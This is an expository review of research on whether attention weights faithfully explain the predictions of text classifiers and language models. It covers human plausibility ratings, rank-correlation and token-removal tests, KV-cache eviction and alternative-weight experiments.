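Wiegreffe and Pinter found good evidence that learned attention picks out useful words. They put the attention weights from a trained LSTM classifier into a simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. They compared the results with those from equal weights and from weights the simpler model learned on its own. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

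| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The LSTM's weights worked best on all four datasets. The gain was largest for diabetes, where the model has to find evidence of the disease in hospital notes that average 1,858 tokens. It was very small for the short film reviews.

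Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". This is importance for the task, whereas faithfulness concerns what a particular model depended on. The LSTM also processes the whole text before it assigns any weights, so the pattern of weights may pass some of the LSTM's conclusion to the simpler model. Bai and colleagues showed that attention can encode a label in this way.

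Words with high attention weights aren't always the ones people would pick. In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne and colleagues (2019) studied a model that decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, the hypothesis "The kids are frowning" contradicts the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera". They compared the words whose attention weights exceeded a threshold with the words that human annotators had highlighted because they considered them essential to each answer.

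In the hypothesis, 46.7 per cent of the words selected by attention were highlighted, compared with 35.2 per cent of all words. In the premise, the figures were 20.0 and 18.5 per cent, so attention did barely better than chance.

They then added three penalties to the loss. The first discouraged evenly spread weights, the second pushed the largest weight towards one, and the third pushed the smallest towards zero. None of the penalties used the human highlights or measured what the prediction depended on. Even so, the F1 score for agreement with the highlights rose from 39.9 to 57.8 out of 100 in the hypothesis, though only from 19.6 to 22.2 in the premise.

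The improvement in the hypothesis is less impressive than it looks, because selecting every word would score about 52. But the share of selected words that people had also highlighted rose from 46.7 to 53.4 per cent, so the penalties did more than make the model select more words. Changing the shape of the weights was enough to make the explanations look more like the ones people gave.

### How people rate attention maps

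Zhong and colleagues asked people directly. Their models predicted how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. They compared ordinary attention with what they call trained attention. Both models learned the task in full. "Trained" means that one of them also learned to attend to words that human annotators had marked as showing the sentiment. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, \hat{A})$$

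Here $\hat{A}$ is the model's attention, and A divides the weight equally among the marked words. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the prediction loss. If the annotator marked only "hurt" and the model gives it a weight of 0.1, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. At a weight of 0.9, the divergence falls to 0.1.

For the rating experiment, they sampled 200 sentences from MPQA, a collection of news articles. Paid online workers saw the maps from both models and judged whether each was a sensible explanation and which was better. In about 700 judgements, the workers rated the trained attention sensible in 93.3 per cent of cases and the ordinary attention in 87.9 per cent. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary attention in 18.0 per cent, and the rest were ties.

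The 87.9 per cent is the more surprising figure, because nobody had taught the ordinary model which words people find important. But the workers did not rate any scrambled or random maps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of training. The sample also included only sentences that both models classified correctly with confidence above 0.5, and a reader can probably justify a map more easily when the prediction is right.

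Approving a map is also easier than choosing the same words independently. In the study by Thorne and colleagues, annotators marked words without seeing any attention weights, and agreement was poor. The tasks differ, but part of the gap may arise because a reader who has seen a map can find a reason for the highlighted words.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the attention was faithful. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and found the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence the most. Then they went through the words from highest to lowest attention weight and counted how many they had to check before reaching that word. On MPQA, they had to check 17.0 words on average with the trained attention, and the words ranked above the most influential one had 0.688 of the total weight. They report that this is worse than their random baseline of 0.5.

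The comparison with 0.5 is misleading because that baseline is correct only when all the weights are about equal. Suppose a sentence has five words with weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the most influential word is equally likely to be any of them. The total weight on the words ranked above it is then 0, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.98, which averages 0.73. A sharp map would therefore average more than 0.5 even if its weights were unrelated to importance.

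The number of words checked is a better measure. Checking words in random order takes half the sentence on average, so chance would give 17 words in a 33-word sentence. Unless the sentences were typically much longer than that, the attention weights were little or no help in finding the most influential word, even though workers had found almost all of the sampled maps sensible.

The second dataset, GFBF, gave a very different result. It consists of sentences in which one thing helps or harms another, such as "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive." In this example, the ordinary model attended to "Medicare" and the trained model to "hurt".

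| Average number of words checked (GFBF) | Ordinary attention | Trained on 100 marked examples | Trained on all marked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach a word marked by people | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| To reach the most influential word, prediction correct | 8.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| To reach the most influential word, prediction wrong | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

On this dataset, the extra training made attention both more plausible and more faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference. People marked fewer than two words per example on average in GFBF but more than four in MPQA, including words that the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

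The extra training also changed how the models made predictions. When the task was only to identify the kind of relation, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent on GFBF and from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent on MPQA. The GFBF model may have become more faithful because it started to rely on the marked words. Plausibility improved on both datasets, so only the replacement test showed that the most attended words were usually the influential ones on GFBF but not on MPQA.

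### Why agreement with people cannot test faithfulness

A model may reach the right answer through a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) deliberately created such a cue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in those labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative.

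Nothing else in the reviews predicted the label, so a model could do well only by using the articles. An LSTM classifier reached over 97 per cent accuracy, yet the articles received only 8.6 per cent of its attention, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Across 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3 per cent. This is probably because the encoder spread information about the articles to other positions before the attention layer received it.

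In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative. They made up 4.1 per cent of the words and received 15.9 per cent of the attention on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 points. In one run, almost all the attention went to these articles, but the pattern disappeared when Zhou and colleagues repeated the training. When they made only the articles in the second half informative, those in the first half got about as much attention as those in the second.

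Now suppose that people rate two maps of a positive review, one highlighting "delicious" and the other highlighting "the":

| What the model relies on | Map highlights "delicious" | Map highlights "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Words about taste | Convincing and faithful | Unconvincing and unfaithful |
| Articles | Convincing but unfaithful | Unconvincing but faithful |

Raters can see which word the map highlights, but not what the model relies on. They would therefore give the "delicious" map the same high rating in both cases, although it is faithful in only one. For the model that relies on articles, they would prefer the unfaithful map. More raters or clearer instructions would not help, because raters still couldn't see what the model relies on.

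The physician's ratings in the study by Mullenbach and colleagues had the same limitation. He saw each medical code with its official description, so he could judge whether a snippet supported the code, but not whether the model had used it. This is why he could rate snippets chosen without the model about as highly.

Agreement with people would be some evidence of faithfulness if accurate models usually relied on the same words as people. Zhong and colleagues expect this of a good enough model, though they note that it isn't always true. But this reasoning assumes that the model doesn't use a spurious cue, and the explanation is often supposed to help check that. Basu and Chakraborty also found the expected relationship almost absent in the three language models they tested.

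A model can also learn to match human highlights without learning which words matter in a particular example. Thorne and colleagues trained one model directly on human highlights, and it matched them more closely than any other method they tried. Its F1 scores were 55.7 for the premise and 65.4 for the hypothesis, compared with 53.7 and 61.6 for LIME, which removes words and observes the effect. But the model tended to highlight words that people often highlight, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", instead of the keywords that would explain the specific example.

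If a model misclassifies a positive review as negative, a faithful explanation should highlight whatever misled it, which may be a word that people wouldn't consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness.

### What plausible explanations are good for

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that some explanations don't need to be faithful. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who defines explainability as a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision. They also cite Mark Riedl, who compares such explanations to the stories people tell to justify their past actions. Those stories can be useful even if they don't accurately describe what happened in the brain.

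If we accept this definition, human ratings are the right test, and it doesn't matter that other attention weights could have produced the same prediction, because there can be more than one plausible story. The position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the claim that most readers of attention maps care about. Rudin introduced the distinction in a paper urging people to use models they can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

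*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people explain things for many reasons, such as to learn, teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame or persuade. A convincing but false account of a model's reasons may persuade users, but it would mislead anyone trying to correct the model or find out what went wrong. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Wiegreffe and Pinter mention evidence that explanations generated after the fact increase users' trust in a system, but this is good only if the system deserves that trust.

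Attention maps still have some uses, such as directing readers to evidence they can check for themselves. If a medical coding system highlights a sentence in a discharge summary, a doctor can read it and decide whether it supports the code. It doesn't matter whether the model relied on that sentence, as long as nobody treats the highlighted sentence as the model's reason for choosing the code.

Attention maps can also suggest hypotheses. If a model attends strongly to "Medicare", a researcher might suspect that it associates the word with negative labels. Replacing "Medicare" with another programme's name and running the model again would test this. The map doesn't have to be faithful, because the evidence comes from the test. Attention is also fast to compute. In the experiments by Thorne and colleagues, it took 0.01 seconds per example, while LIME took 64 seconds. But researchers should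 not rely on attention alone, because in most of the beer review models it would not have led anyone to suspect the articles.

Auditing is different because the auditor wants to know whether the model depends on something it shouldn't. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that detects cancer in X-rays, some of which come from a specialist cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner of each image. The stamp predicts cancer because the centre has more cancer patients, so a model could learn to use it. A map that highlights a suspicious patch of tissue would reassure a doctor, but the model might still be using the stamp. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide this kind of failure.

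Even a map that highlights a spurious cue may not convince people to reject the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained an image classifier to distinguish birds from dogs, using photographs whose backgrounds revealed which animal was shown. The explanations, which did not use attention, correctly emphasised the backgrounds. But people who saw them were unsure whether the model was reliable and did not reject it outright. Their hesitation may have been partly justified, because Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this dataset could also classify the animals without the backgrounds.

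Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it in an audit, by training a model that has to rely on a known cue and checking that the method highlights it. Attention failed this check in the beer reviews.

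## Whether the most attended tokens matter most

Zhou and colleagues planted the cue in the beer reviews, so they knew what the model relied on and could show that attention failed as a measure of importance. For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to measure each token's importance, usually by removing it or computing a gradient, and then check whether the tokens with the most attention also rank highest. They began running these tests on small text classifiers in 2019 and now also run them on language models with billions of parameters. Attention does better than a random ranking in most tests, but it often does worse than other measures that take little compute, and the results depend heavily on the model and the removal method.

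### Comparing whole rankings

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital notes. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge how one sentence relates to another. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by two measures of importance, leave-one-out and the gradient multiplied by the word's input vector. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient.

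They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Most of the models had a recurrent encoder, which mixes information between words before the attention layer. For comparison, Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that transforms each word's vector separately, so the attention layer takes a weighted average of individual words. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure. The ranges cover separate averages for the two predicted classes.

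| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
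| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On the IMDB reviews, attention and gradients put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order with the recurrent encoder and about 83 per cent with the averaging encoder. The texts and the attention formula were the same, so the difference comes from the encoder.

The averaging encoder does better because each word can affect the output only through its own position. If the attention weights stay fixed and we ignore a bias term in the encoder, the importance of word t in a two-class model is proportional to

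$$\alpha_t\,\lvert w \cdot v_t \rvert$$

where w is the output layer's weight vector and $v_t$ is the word's value vector. The attention weight is a factor in the word's importance, so the two rankings differ only because $w \cdot v_t$ varies between words. With a recurrent encoder, changing the word at position 40 also changes the vectors at positions 39, 41 and beyond, and each of these has its own attention weight. The weight at position 40 then accounts for only part of the word's effect.

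Holding the weights fixed favors attention in this comparison because it removes the effect a word has by changing the weights. But leave-one-out lets the weights change, and its agreement with attention was also much higher with the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. The difference between encoders suggests that much of the error comes from reading a weight on a mixed vector as a weight on a word.

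Jain and Wallace suggest that agreement is better when a few telltale words indicate the positive class, as in the diabetes notes. Their figures only partly support this. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.38 for notes the model classified as showing diabetes and 0.47 for the others.

### Do the other measures agree with each other?

One objection to these results is that Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose two methods agree exactly on the two most important words in a 20-word text but put the other 18 in random order. Of the 190 pairs of words, 37 include at least one of the two important words. The methods agree on these 37 pairs and, on average, on half of the rest, so τ is about 37/190, or 0.19. For a 179-word review with five important words, it would be about 0.06.

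Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem of noise from unimportant words but give two reasons to think it doesn't explain their results. Such noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet these two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise should also have reduced agreement when the model used the averaging encoder.

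These are good replies, but gradients and leave-one-out both measure changes in the same output, so they may agree even on the order of words with tiny effects. Attention could then have a lower τ and still give the most weight to the few words that matter most. Jain and Wallace concede that attention's agreement with these measures may be strong for the top words alone.

A second objection is that the measures of importance may disagree with each other. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five newer measures, including LIME and two ways of approximating Shapley values. They tested a recurrent model and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and used rollout to calculate DistilBERT's attention scores.

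| Average τ | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between the other measures | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other measures | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the recurrent model, the other measures agreed with each other much better than with attention, which supports Jain and Wallace. In DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other measures slightly better than they agreed with each other. Even the two approximations of Shapley values had an average τ with each other of only 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. A low correlation with these measures is therefore weak evidence against attention as a measure of importance in a transformer.

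The disagreement doesn't prove that the measures are wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values also disagreed about "a dull boring film", although both calculations were correct.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) also shows that explanations can look alike while their rankings hardly correlate. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ between them was 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and suggest having people check whether explanations match their intuition, possibly along with other tests. But human intuition can only show whether an explanation is plausible. A better way to avoid the problems of rank correlation is to remove the top-ranked items and see how much the prediction changes.

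### Removing vectors until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the most important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, which is easier than identifying the most important words. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. They left the encoder unchanged, so any mixing between words before the attention layer could not count against attention.

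In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others combined words into sentence vectors and then applied a final attention layer to those vectors.

The first results supported attention weights fairly well as a measure of importance. Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the vector with the largest weight with that of removing a random one. The most attended vector nearly always had the larger effect, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually close. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing only the most attended sentence changed the predicted class in 8 to 12 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with about 1 to 3 per cent for removing only the random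 sentence.

In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, however, neither removal changed the class, even though most texts had fewer than 20 sentences. This is partly because several sentences in a text often support the same answer.

They therefore removed vectors one at a time, from most to least attended, until the predicted class changed. If another ranking can change the class with fewer removals, attention has not put the most important vectors first. They compared attention with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much the model's confidence in its decision would rise if a vector's attention weight increased.

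Suppose a model classifies a four-sentence review as positive when its weighted sum is above zero:

| Sentence | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin. | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| It lasts two hours. | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The acting is superb. | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The sound is poor. | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.3 |

If we remove sentences in order of attention, the total stays positive until we remove the third, "The acting is superb." The gradient ranking puts that sentence first because it has the highest value, so the decision changes after one removal. Rescaling the remaining weights doesn't affect these results, because it can't change the sign of the total.

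The 16 models with encoders covered the two designs, two kinds of encoder and four datasets. In 10 of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Attention often needed fewer removals than a random order, but in many cases it needed far more than the gradient ranking.

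The gradient ranking does better partly because it accounts for whether a vector counted for or against the decision, which attention weights cannot show. In the example, removing sentences in order of attention weight wastes the first removal on a sentence that counted against the decision. The test therefore shows that attention is a poor guide to what supported a decision, but it is less informative about whether attention finds vectors with large effects in either direction.

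For several combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts also kept their original class until nearly every vector had been removed. This was most striking in recurrent models with a single attention layer, which classified texts that often contained hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder had spread the evidence across many positions. Consistent with this, decisions changed much sooner in models whose encoder mixed each word only with two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder.

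In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, much as it did with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. But these models were less accurate. In those with a single attention layer, removing the recurrent encoder reduced accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

The most favourable evidence also concerns the vectors that enter the attention layer. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, put the most attended vector from every text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the vectors and the model's outputs, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then checked whether groups with higher attention had more mutual information, using a version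 of Kendall's τ that gives the top ranks more influence.

The average τ was 0.92 for recurrent models that compute attention scores with a small network, as most models in the 2019 debate did. Across all the encoders tested, the average was 0.80 with this kind of attention but only 0.45 with dot-product attention, which transformers use. The rankings were also less reliable when the attention weights were nearly equal.

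The τ of 0.92 describes groups of vectors from a whole dataset, so it is not directly comparable with Jain and Wallace's 0.37, and the most attended vector in a particular text may still be uninformative. A vector can also contain information about the output that the model never uses. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect the vectors to the input words. Their result is compatible with Jain and Wallace's, because attention could select informative vectors whose information came from other words.

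### Language models

Basu and Chakraborty avoided rank correlation by comparing the 20 per cent of tokens that received the most attention with random sets of tokens. They tested seven language models, averaging the attention weights over all layers and heads. The win rate is the percentage of 50 random sets that preserved the model's original prediction less well than the most attended tokens did, so chance level is 50 per cent.

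In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79 per cent of the difference (0.22/0.28). If 46 of the 50 random selections preserve less, the win rate is 92 per cent.

The table shows attention's win rates on four tasks. The first figure in each cell comes from deleting the other tokens, and the second from replacing them with tokens from other texts.

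| Model | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews | Sentence relations | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61 / 52 | 44 / 38 | 64 / 68 | 71 / 73 |
| LFM2 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 49 | 67 / 66 | 57 / 51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53 / 53 | 71 / 92 | 86 / 43 | 56 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53 / 52 | 53 / 75 | 85 / 74 | 48 / 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68 / 60 | 95 / 96 | 77 / 78 | 62 / 60 |
| Mistral | 58 / 56 | 84 / 90 | 71 / 68 | 52 / 43 |
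| DeepSeek | 62 / 54 | 85 / 81 | 64 / 66 | 49 / 47 |

The average win rate was 64 per cent with deletion and 62 per cent with replacement. Attention was therefore usually informative, but often only slightly better than chance. It did worse than chance in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task with deletion, and in 7 with replacement. Qwen's attention did well on every task, while LFM2's was near chance on both kinds of film review.

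Even the wording of the prompt made a large difference. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate ranged from 43 to 73 per cent across five versions of the instruction. A good result for one model and task therefore gives little reason to trust attention weights with a different model or task.

A high win rate also didn't mean that people would choose the same tokens, since its correlation with human annotations was close to zero.

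With deletion, gradient explanations fell below chance in 14 of the 28 combinations, compared with 4 for attention. Basu and Chakraborty looked closely at four short film reviews that Llama 3.1 classified. In three of them, the gradient ranking selected the word "a" and ignored adjectives such as "tender" and "heartfelt". The ranking's win rate was zero on all four reviews, with both deletion and replacement. If gradients often miss the important tokens, critics shouldn't count disagreement with gradients against attention in these models. However, gradients also had the highest win rate in the English tests, 97 per cent for Llama 3.1 on sentence relations.

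Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, got better results for gradients using a less abrupt test. They randomly set tokens' input vectors to zero instead of deleting a fixed set of tokens. Tokens with higher importance scores were more likely to be kept in one version of the test and more likely to be zeroed in the other.

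Huang and Chan found that an earlier form of this test was unfair because a method that gives high scores to many tokens keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. They therefore adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same share of the text.

One study tested two language models on five datasets. When high-scoring tokens were more likely to be kept, last-layer attention and plain gradients both preserved the model's output better than random scores in all ten combinations. When high-scoring tokens were more likely to be removed, attention changed the output more than random scores in seven of the ten. No method was best in every case. Since gradients beat random scores in the first test, the poor gradient results in Basu and Chakraborty's study may be partly due to keeping only the top 20 per cent of tokens.

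Results are also mixed because heads differ, so averaging them can hide the useful ones. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give the example of the language model Phi-3.5-mini answering a question about a player's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated parts of the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report that earlier attention-based methods were accurate at finding the source of an answer for some language models and highly inaccurate for others.

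### Unnatural inputs

All these tests remove or alter part of the input, so a prediction may change because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews, attention had a win rate of 60 per cent if they deleted the other tokens, but only 13 per cent if they replaced those tokens with a marker for an unknown word. The model and its attention weights were the same, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the altered text.

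Comparing attention with random selections of tokens helps because the random selections also produce strange texts. Without this comparison, almost any explanation can look good, since removing a large part of a text usually harms the prediction. But the comparison doesn't remove the problem completely, because one selection may happen to leave a more natural phrase than another, and a model may react to that.

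Unnatural inputs don't always favour attention, either. For Llama 3.2 on the IMDB reviews, the win rate was 71 per cent with deletion and 92 per cent with replacement, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very little coherent text. Serrano and Smith reduced the problem by removing vectors inside the model and rescaling the weights. Without rescaling, the sum would have been smaller than any the output layer had received in training. But such a test no longer measures the importance of words.

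### Deciding what a language model can forget

Some software uses attention weights to decide which tokens a language model doesn't need. As a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) calculate in *H2O* that this cache takes up 180 gigabytes when a model with 30 billion parameters processes 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once.

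Zhang and colleagues save memory by discarding tokens when the cache is full. They always keep the most recent tokens, and from the rest they discard the one that has received the least total attention from later positions. With 20 per cent of the cache, the language model OPT-30B did about as well on six tasks as it did with the full cache. When they masked the tokens with the highest attention totals, accuracy collapsed.

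This is good evidence that tokens with little attention can usually be discarded, but weaker evidence that the most attended tokens are the most important. A small weight multiplies a token's value vector by a small number, so discarding the token changes little unless the vector is unusually long. Other tokens' vectors may also contain information about a word before it is removed from the cache, so the model can still use the word's meaning without its original vectors.

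The collapse after masking the most attended tokens is also hard to interpret, because those tokens probably include attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with line breaks showed that a model can depend on a position without depending on the word there.

Adding up the attention each token receives also favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Suppose every position in a 100-token text divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier tokens. The first token then receives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, while the fiftieth receives about 0.7 and the last 0.01, a difference due entirely to position. Some methods reduce this bias by counting only attention from recent positions.

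Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, improved the method by multiplying each token's total attention by the size of its value vector (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). They tested it on 16 long-text tasks, such as question answering and summarization, while keeping half of the cache. The new score beat attention alone on 12 of the 16 tasks for each of two language models.

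The average scores across the 16 tasks for one of these models, LLaMA2-7B-chat, show how much each part of the method contributes:

| Tokens kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 32.7 |
| Half: the first few and the most recent | 30.0 |
| Half: chosen by total attention | 31.8 |
| Half: chosen by total attention × vector size | 32.2 |

Keeping only the first few and the most recent tokens, regardless of the text's content, lowers the score by 2.6 points. Choosing tokens by attention recovers about two-thirds of this loss, so attention does help identify useful tokens. Adding vector size as a criterion recovers about half of the remaining loss. The gain is sometimes larger. On one question-answering task, adding vector size raised the other model's score from 33.0 to 36.9, compared with 39.3 for the full cache.

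The improved score needs an exception for attention sinks. Their value vectors are so short that the formula would discard them, so Guo and colleagues always keep the first few tokens. Multiplying attention by vector size estimates how much a token adds to a head's output, but not what would happen if the token were removed.

Developers still disagree about whether to consider the length of value vectors when scoring tokens. *SelKV* (2026) calls attention alone an incomplete measure and scores tokens by their contribution, while *R-KV* (2025), which compresses the cache of models that write out long chains of reasoning, estimates importance from attention. *DepthKV* (2026) uses both kinds of score. *KVCompose* (2025) found that the lengths of value vectors can vary by a factor of almost 100, but concluded from its tests that attention alone was reliable for choosing what to keep.

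## Whether different attention weights would change the prediction

Researchers can also change only the attention weights, leaving the words and vectors in place. Jain and Wallace argued that if an attention map explains a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a map of the new weights would explain it equally well, leaving no reason to prefer the original map.

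The earlier review "a truly dull film" passes this test. "Dull" had a weight of 0.76 and "film" had 0.10. If we swap these weights, the sum that decides the prediction rises from −2.18 to 0.46, and the probability of a positive review rises from 0.10 to 0.61. The prediction changes because the two words have very different value vectors. If a recurrent encoder had instead spread the negative sentiment across the whole sentence, so that all four vectors had a value of about −2.2, the probability would stay at about 0.10 whatever the weights were.

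### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace ran each text through the encoder once and kept the resulting vectors. They then randomly reassigned the attention weights among the positions and ran the output layer again, repeating this 100 times. They measured the change in the prediction by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lvert \hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i} \rvert$$

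Here $\hat y_{1i}$ and $\hat y_{2i}$ are the probabilities of class i before and after the change. With two classes, the distance is how much the probability of either class changes, so going from 0.10 to 0.61 is a distance of 0.51.

In their example of a scathing film review, "waste" had the largest weight, and the model gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. Many texts in the other datasets also had a large weight on one word, but shuffling the weights changed the prediction little.

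The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted from a hospital note that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace again attribute this to a few telltale words, because the predicted probability of diabetes drops when those words lose their weight. Shuffling made much less difference when the model predicted that a patient did not have diabetes, which makes sense, because if no word is evidence of diabetes, it hardly matters which words get the weight.

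### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle may miss the most different weights that give the same prediction, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha), \qquad \bar\alpha = \tfrac12(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)$$

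The KL divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and has a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when no word has weight in both sets. Exchanging the weights of "dull" and "film" gives a divergence of 0.29.

For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that diverged most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the scathing review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the probability at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. Very different weights were only slightly harder to find when the original attention put a large weight on one word. The diabetes task was again an exception, with much smaller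 divergences for notes that the model classified as showing diabetes.

The limit of 0.01 is much looser for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. If the original probability is 0.01, the sum before the logistic function is about −4.6. The alternative weights can produce any sum below about −3.9, even −10, because the probability then stays between 0 and 0.02. If the original probability is 0.5, the sum has to stay between about −0.04 and 0.04. So when a prediction is confident, the alternative weights may considerably change the evidence reaching the output layer and still count as giving the same prediction.

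The search can also find alternative weights by shifting attention to a repeated word. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an example in which the text was "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question was where Sandra is. The model attended to "garden" in Sandra's sentence, while the alternative weights favoured "garden" in John's. The prediction changed by only 0.003, which is unsurprising because both words supply the correct answer. The original weights therefore don't prove that the model had found the right sentence.

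### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter raised two main objections to these experiments. One is that the alternative weights don't come from any model. In a trained classifier, a single learned scoring function produces the weights for every text, and training adjusts it together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace instead replaced the weights directly, separately for each text. The search could adjust every weight in a review and only had to keep one output probability almost unchanged, so its success is unsurprising. The proof that different weights can produce the same output has a similar gap, since the head may be unable to compute those weights.

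Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. But this possibility doesn't fully answer their argument, because the experiment tests whether the prediction required the original weights. Changing one component while holding the others fixed is a normal way to test that, even if the altered state would never occur in practice.

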